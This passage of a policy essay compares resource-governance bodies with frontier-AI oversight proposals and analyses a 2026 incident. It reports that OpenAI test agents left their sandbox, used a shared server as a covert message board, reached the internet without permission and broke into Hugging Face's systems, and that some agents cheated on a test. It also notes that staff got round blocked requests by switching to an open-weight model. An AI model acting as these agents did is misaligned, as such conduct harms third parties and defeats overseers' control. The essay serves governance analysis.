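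So far, the comparison overstates what has been proposed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and names no thresholds. The statement also has no voting rule, and nobody has yet said who would send inspectors or punish a country that refused them. The institution's only definite task would be to call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold.

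Even that could be useful if it came with a rule for what happens next. Members might agree, for example, that a model crossing the threshold could not go on sale in their countries for 30 days unless they voted to allow it sooner. A country would then gain nothing by delaying the meeting. Without such a rule, governments could meet and fail to agree while the developer continued.

The statement appeals to hesitant countries mostly because of the expertise it promises. Few governments can test a frontier model themselves, and the signatories promise to help countries in every region get scientific capacity and trusted evaluations. This help is valuable to Kenya and Moldova, which both signed, but much less so to the United States, which has its own testing centre and most of the developers. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all absent at the launch, according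 to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wanted the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. He is probably right about the timing, but the EU can enforce its own law while it negotiates. It will also need other governments' help with models that companies develop and use entirely outside Europe.

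Seven weeks later, a smaller group signed a more detailed statement, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The signatories were nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Britain, France and Japan joined this time, but Germany, Australia and Singapore, which had signed in September, did not. The United States and China were again absent, as were Google and Meta.

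The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format, so that a test in Tokyo can be compared with one in London. Developers promise to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This covers the stage at which the OpenAI agents escaped, and on which the EU's law is weakest. Cohere signed too, although in September its chief executive had accused the larger laboratories of forming a cartel. Governments took part this time, and national authorities are to set or recognise the standards.

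Enforcement stays with those national authorities. The signatories also commit to sharing information, reporting incidents and setting up early warning systems, but they have not yet decided whether this requires a new mechanism for cooperation. The declaration creates no voting process or inspectorate, so its value depends on whether each government turns the commitments into law.

### Australia's regulator and Britain's coalition

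Australia announced a day after the Paris meeting that it would do so, although it had not signed the declaration. It had its own reason, since OpenAI agents had got into a government health website there, and the government called the company's disclosure inadequate.

Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan for a new regulator, advised by the country's AI Safety Institute, to enforce six duties on frontier developers. They would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents quickly, publish a safety framework and keep up with new standards. There is no draft law yet, and the government has not said which companies would count as frontier developers, how fast they would have to report incidents or how large the penalties would be.

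A parliamentary committee also recommended limiting the use of a company's voluntary incident disclosures in enforcement against it. The government's announcement did not mention this, but the government has separately agreed to explore similar protections. These could encourage companies to report incidents they would otherwise hide, much as mild treatment under the Montreal Protocol encourages countries to report when they exceed their limits. The protection should not cover a company that reports only after someone else has found the breach.

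Australia alone would have less leverage than the EU. If a developer earns 2% of its revenue in Australia, it might leave rather than accept a rule that costs it 3% of its worldwide revenue. If countries that together provide 30% of its revenue adopt the same rule, leaving would cost it more than complying. Common standards would also spare the developer from preparing a different set of tests for each regulator.

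According to The National, the British government wants to use its G20 presidency to set up a regulatory "coalition of the willing" of that kind, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to outline his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida in December. He has not yet said which countries would join, whether they would vote on common rules or what they would do about a developer that broke them. The United States is hosting the meeting, and its president has promised not to stifle AI.

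## How the designs compare when nothing is being depleted

The bodies that govern salmon, Arctic wildlife, tuna and ozone-depleting chemicals limit an amount that their members can count. Those that govern brokers, nuclear plants and AI models set conditions instead, so their members have no total to divide among themselves.

| Body | Seats | Voting rule | Deadlock default | Unit limited | Allocation | Monitoring | Revision | Sanction |
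|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puget Sound salmon | State and tribes, with equal authority | Both must agree | Fishing stops for a side without federal clearance | Share of each run that fishing may kill | Up to half each | Daily catch reports and a joint audit | Every year | Repayment from later shares |
| Nunavut wildlife | Four Inuit and four government appointees, plus a chair | Board decides, subject to a minister | Minister has the last word | Animals harvested | Set by the land-claim agreement | Surveys and hunters' reports | When the board makes a new decision | Wildlife law |
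| Eastern bluefin tuna | One per member, with the EU as one | Consensus in practice, with a right to object | Formula sets the total, with a 10% cut if members deadlock over a declining stock | Tonnes caught | National quotas, largely from past catches | Catch documents, observers and cameras | Every three years | Repayment from later quotas |
| Montreal Protocol | One per party | Consensus, or two thirds with majorities of developing and other countries | Agreed timetable continues | Tonnes weighted by ozone damage | Share of each country's past use | National reports and independent air samples | Review at least every four years | Caution or loss of treaty rights |
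| FINRA (brokers) | 11 public, 10 industry and the chief executive | Board, then the SEC | Draft rule takes effect if the SEC misses its deadline | Firms' conduct | None | Examinations and matching trade records | No fixed date | Fines, bars and expulsion |
| INPO (nuclear plants) | Power companies | INPO grades plants itself | Plant keeps running unless the federal regulator acts | Quality of operation | None | Visits about every two years | As best practice improves | Private grades and higher premiums |
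| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Commerce Department, with licensed verifiers | Secretary of Commerce decides | Model stays in use | A model's catastrophic risk | None | Verifier's report every six months | No fixed date | Temporary order against a model |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, advised by the member states | Commission decides | Model stays on sale | Models with systemic risk | None | Evaluations and expert alerts | No fixed date | Withdrawal and fines |

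The Standards Authority for Frontier AI has no row because its founders had not published its seats, votes or penalties by early December 2026.

The bodies divide in much the same way by what happens when no decision is made. If the salmon, wildlife, tuna or ozone negotiators fail to agree, fishing stops, a minister decides or an earlier limit applies, depending on the body. If officials do nothing about a broker's rule, a reactor or an AI model, the industry usually carries on. A closed fishing season is easier to accept because the fish left in the water breed.

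### Eight principles, and the parts that need a stock

In *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom drew eight design principles from fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. Some parts of them make sense only if use can deplete the resource.

| Principle | Part that needs a stock | Part that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | What the resource includes | Who belongs to the group |
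| Rules that fit local conditions | How much members may take, given what the stock can bear | Costs in proportion to benefits |
| Users help to change the rules | None | All of it |
| Accountable monitoring | Checks on the state of the stock | Checks on members' behaviour |
| Graduated sanctions | None | Penalties that start small and grow |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | None | All of it |
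| Governments let users organise | None | All of it |
| Small bodies nested in larger ones | None | All of it |

The evidence for the principles is good, at least for communities that manage natural resources. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, coded 91 studies and 77 cases. A case supported a principle if a successful community followed it or a failing one did not. Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones. However, many case reports did not mention some of the principles, and a correlation does not show that following a principle caused the success.

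Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, asked whether the principles extend to global resources and the risks of new technologies. He thought drawing boundaries made no sense in those cases, but that fitting rules to conditions might be possible. He kept the other six principles and added four, including investing in science and planning for the institution itself to change.

Frontier AI is easier to govern than Stern's main example, the climate, in one respect. Billions of people burn fuel, but only a handful of developers train frontier models, so an oversight body can identify who its members should be. This holds until a developer publishes its model for anyone to run.

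*From Firms to Computation* (2025) reads the principles even more broadly, as ways to restrain destructive competition inside a group while leaving room for experiments. This supports using most of them where there is no stock to deplete, but three are harder to apply to AI than the table suggests.

- Ostrom's users mostly bear the cost of their own overuse. Stern points out that the people harmed by a global problem are often not those who cause it. If only developers help to write the rules, a company such as Hugging Face has no say in the tests that put it at risk.
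- Graduated sanctions assume that there will be a second offence. They suit late reports and missing logs better than a catastrophe, where the first offence may do all the damage.
- Competition law limits how far rival developers may organise themselves, whereas Ostrom's principle asks governments to let users write their own rules.

### How models differ from fish

Suppose overfishing has cut the stock in the earlier fishery example to 20,000 tonnes, where it grows by 6,400 tonnes a year. If the fleets stay in port for a year, they give up those 6,400 tonnes and the stock reaches 26,400. It then grows by about 7,770 tonnes a year, so the fleets can land roughly 1,370 tonnes more every year. They make up the lost catch in just under five years.

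A developer that withholds a model for a year gets no such return. The sales it gives up do not grow, and by the end of the year a rival may have something better to sell. The developer gains time for safety work, but that time is valuable only if somebody does the work, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Restraint may benefit the public as much as it does in a fishery, but the developer has less reason to choose it.

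Outsiders can profit from others' restraint in both fishing and AI. A boat that ignores the quota finds more fish when other boats obey it. AI customers can switch suppliers much faster than anyone can build a new fleet, and Hugging Face switched while investigating the July attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attacker's commands with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and ran it on their own computers.

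Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards, and the commercial developers might well have fixed the problem with an access tier for security teams. But attackers can switch models too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities of those used in the attack. A limit on a few developers may therefore give defenders some months to prepare, but not lasting protection.

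Mistakes with published models are also permanent. A fisheries commission that sets a limit too high can lower it the next year, and the stock will usually recover if it has not fallen too far. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but once it publishes the weights, the oversight body cannot recall the copies. Stern gives the lack of a second chance as one reason people cannot manage global resources by trial and error. An oversight body could allow some trial and error for hosted models, but it should ask for much stronger evidence before a developer publishes weights.

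Bodies overseeing AI deployment also lack an estimate of how much use is safe. Even fisheries managers, who do estimate safe catches, can be badly wrong. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) describes how Canadian scientists overestimated the northern cod before it collapsed. They treated several populations as one and relied on catches far offshore. Inshore fishermen, who were landing smaller and smaller fish, doubted the estimates. The fishermen were right, and better surveys could have shown it in time. For AI deployment, nobody knows what survey would show that ten million agent tasks a month are safe and twelve million are not.

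Dietz and colleagues write that a resource is easier to govern when users can monitor it cheaply, change is moderate, people meet and know one another, outsiders are easy to exclude, and users support enforcement. Frontier AI does best on personal contact, because few people run the leading laboratories. Support for enforcement is mixed, since some developers have invited evaluators in and others reject joint rules. Frontier AI does poorly on the other three conditions, because monitoring is expensive, change is fast, and outsiders are hard to exclude. Few resources meet all five conditions, so these weaknesses are a reason to expect difficulty but not to abandon governance.

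### What might run out after all

The best reply is that AI does draw on shared resources that can run out. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) applies all eight of Ostrom's principles to data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy. He argues that each of these resources can run short in a way that matters for governance. For example, copying a dataset leaves the original intact, but the people who document it, host it and defend its licence have limited time.

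His definition of a commons, however, depends on who makes the decisions, not on how quickly the resource runs out. Universities that share a supercomputer form a commons in this sense. This example shows that people can govern parts of AI together, but not that each model release uses up a shared supply of safety.

One party's use of computing power leaves less for others, but its owners can exclude other users, so most of it is private property rather than a common pool. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) reports that about 90% of the computing power behind leading AI systems is in two countries. The record of permit trading is mixed. Dietz and colleagues count trading in CFC production quotas among the less successful schemes, and say results depend on factors such as how predictable the stock is and how clearly the permits are defined.

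Public trust comes closer to a common pool. If one developer's accident makes people distrust them all, each developer has a reason to watch the others, as American nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island. But ordinary use doesn't deplete trust the way accidents do. A developer that releases ten reliable models may leave the public more trusting than before, so a quota would limit releases when the problem is accidents. An accident may also affect developers unevenly, because customers who leave one can go to its rival.

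The capacity to absorb harm is the strongest candidate for a resource that AI deployment could deplete. Suppose software maintainers can fix 500 serious flaws a month, and two developers' tools each find 200. The maintainers keep up until a third developer's tool finds another 250 a month. The total is then 650, so the backlog grows by 150 a month and reaches 900 after half a year. A cap of 500 discoveries a month would stop the backlog from growing, and the three developers could divide it into quotas, much as fishing fleets divide a catch.

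Unlike a fishery's carrying capacity, the limit of 500 depends on AI. If the same tools helped maintainers fix 700 flaws a month, no cap would be necessary, and a cap on using the tools might slow repairs as well as discoveries. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, and says this took hours rather than the usual days. If the body checked maintainers' capacity often, a volume cap could still work for a steady load such as unpatched flaws, but not for a single disaster.

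The tests that an oversight body relies on can also be depleted. In July some of OpenAI's agents read the public paper and code for the test they were taking, and most of them had already obtained the answer by cheating. Each model that learns the answers makes a shared test less useful to every other developer. The members would need to ration attempts, keep some questions secret and require each developer to contribute new ones, and someone would have to check how much of the test remained uncompromised. Even the parts of Ostrom's principles that assume a depletable stock apply fairly directly here.

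### The attack on Hugging Face, day by day

The July attack is a useful test of the designs because OpenAI has published a detailed account of it. The company was running ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to see what its models could do. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers, played a smaller part. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's August 26 technical report.

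| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | An agent in a training run leaves a note on a shared software server, asking for a missing file. Other agents start using the server as a message board. |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees message-board activity and some of the forbidden internet use. |
| June 26–27 | Agents gain administrator access to the server. A monitoring tool raises an alert and staff trace it to ExploitGym. On-call staff advise that they do not need to stop the run. |
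| July 4–6 | The agents' activity makes the server fail. OpenAI discovers the break-in, takes the server offline and closes the holes it has found. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and build a new message board. |
| July 10–13 | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials and, from July 11, break into its production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was responsible. |
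| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test runs. It connects them to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its role. |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives, including one version that it had missed at first. |

OpenAI stopped the runs more than three weeks after the June alert and about nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response.

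### Who would have known, and who could have stopped it

The next table is a thought experiment in which each body already governed OpenAI's internal tests in the summer of 2026 and applied its usual rules to them. In reality, none of them did. The dates are estimates from the public timeline.

| Design | When outsiders would probably have known | Who could have ordered a stop | What the default would have done |
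|---|---|---|---|
| Co-equal board with salmon-style rules | Late May to late June, through shared data | One side, on 48 hours' notice | Kept the tests closed on July 7 |
| Nunavut-style board | When OpenAI or its staff told the board | A minister, after the board's decision | Left the choice to the minister |
| Tuna-style commission | At the November meeting, or in May with an observer on site | OpenAI's own government | Continued the old limit, perhaps 10% lower the next year |
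| Ozone-style treaty | July 16, from the victim | OpenAI's own government | Continued the existing rules |
| FINRA-style body | Soon after July 16, by matching two companies' records | The body, probably after a hearing | Let the tests continue until then |
| INPO-style peer review | At the next visit, perhaps a year or more later | Nobody in the body | Let the tests continue |
| FRONTIER Act verifier | Late May to late June if it was watching, otherwise in its next report | Secretary of Commerce, for a catastrophic risk | Let the tests continue |
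| EU AI Act | After a report from OpenAI or the victim | European Commission, with doubtful authority over the unreleased model | Let the tests continue |
| Embedded evaluator alone | Late May to late June | Nobody outside OpenAI | Let the tests continue |
| Mehta's warning system | Late May to late June, if staff filed a report | OpenAI, following a plan prepared in advance | Continued the existing rules |

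A release gate would not have applied, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model. Computing permits would not have revealed what the agents were doing. The FRONTIER Act's secretary might also have lacked grounds to act, because in late June probably no one could have shown a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, much as air samples revealed the illegal CFC-11, but it could not identify the source. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation. A body that held both companies' logs, as FINRA holds records of both sides of a trade, might have identified OpenAI a few days sooner,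 but the break-in was over by July 16.

Preventing it required someone to act on what was happening inside OpenAI. An embedded evaluator could have seen the warning signs in May and June, but some of OpenAI's own staff did see them. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The cod fishermen's doubts went unused in much the same way. An evaluator would have helped only if they could report directly to someone who could act, inside or outside the company.

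Developers could also warn one another. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, eventually found four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Under an INPO-style rule requiring members to report near misses promptly, Anthropic might have started that search in June.

OpenAI had the authority to stop the tests at any time. It stopped using the damaged server on July 5 and resumed testing on July 7, four days before agents broke into Hugging Face. The decision to resume was probably the best chance to prevent the attack, and it was when the deadlock default would have mattered most. If a second party had been required to approve the restart and had refused, the salmon-style default would have kept testing stopped. Under the American bill or the European law, testing would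 have gone ahead unless an official intervened in time.

Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this kind of veto to a rocket launch, where any one station can hold the countdown by answering "no-go". An oversight body could adopt the same rule for high-risk tests after a security breach, so that the developer cannot restart them until an independent person agrees.

That person might still have said yes on July 7. OpenAI had closed the holes it knew about, and its new barriers failed partly because the agents found unknown flaws. A rule that stops tests after every breach would also produce false alarms. If a developer had twenty false alarms a year and each stopped testing for three days, it would lose sixty days of testing. That might be acceptable if the rule covered only tests with safeguards turned off, but stopping all research for that long would be very disruptive.

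Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and another independent group, Redwood Research, to examine only July 7 to 13 in the later outside review. That period excluded the decisions in May and June not to stop. Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* adds that METR's review was meant to be brief and to answer a set list of questions rather than search for root causes. An oversight body should itself choose the period a review covers and the questions it answers.

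### Limits that go out of date between meetings

Most of these bodies revise their limits too slowly for AI. Ho and colleagues' measurements imply roughly one advance per year as large as that from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. At that pace, developers would make three such advances between revisions of the tuna limit. The next table shows how such delays would affect a fixed limit on computing power, using two of the yearly efficiency gains discussed earlier.

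| Cycle | Length | Effective compute allowed at the end, if efficiency triples each year | If it grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon season | 1 year | 3 times the original | 6 times |
| FINRA's rule on outside jobs | 18 months | 5 times | 15 times |
| EU computing threshold, unchanged so far | 2 years | 9 times | 36 times |
| Tuna formula | 3 years | 27 times | 216 times |
| Montreal Protocol review, at the latest | 4 years | 81 times | about 1,300 times |

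The larger figures are doubtful, because nobody knows whether efficiency will keep growing at a constant rate for four years. But even over the yearly salmon cycle, a fixed limit would lose two thirds of its force at the lower growth rate.

The members could work backwards from the error they are willing to accept. If the best models improve by g points a year, and the members do not want a safety test to fall more than d points behind, the longest gap between revisions is

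d/g years.

On Ho and colleagues' scale, g is about 0.55 per year. If the members chose a d of 0.1, a little under a fifth of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, they would have to revise the test every 66 days. If progress became twice as fast, they would have to revise it every 33 days.

The state and the tribes need about two months to negotiate one salmon season. An AI body that took that long to negotiate would have to start again almost as soon as it finished. It would do better to let technical staff update the tests under a rule agreed in advance, as the tuna scientists do with their formula. The members would then meet once a year to decide which capabilities count as dangerous. The staff would need protection from the developers, since a small change to a test could decide whether a company may launch its product.

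Even a 66-day cycle is too slow for an emergency. Sixty days passed between the first note on the agents' message board and their break-in to Hugging Face's systems, so the members might not have met in that time. Stock exchanges deal with sudden falls by halting trade at a level fixed in advance, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note. An AI body could similarly decide at a regular meeting that unauthorised internet access during a high-risk test stops that test at once. That rule would have required OpenAI to stop the affected tests on July 8, three days before the break-in, if its monitoring had caught the access that day. A rule that also covered training runs would have applied from May 26.
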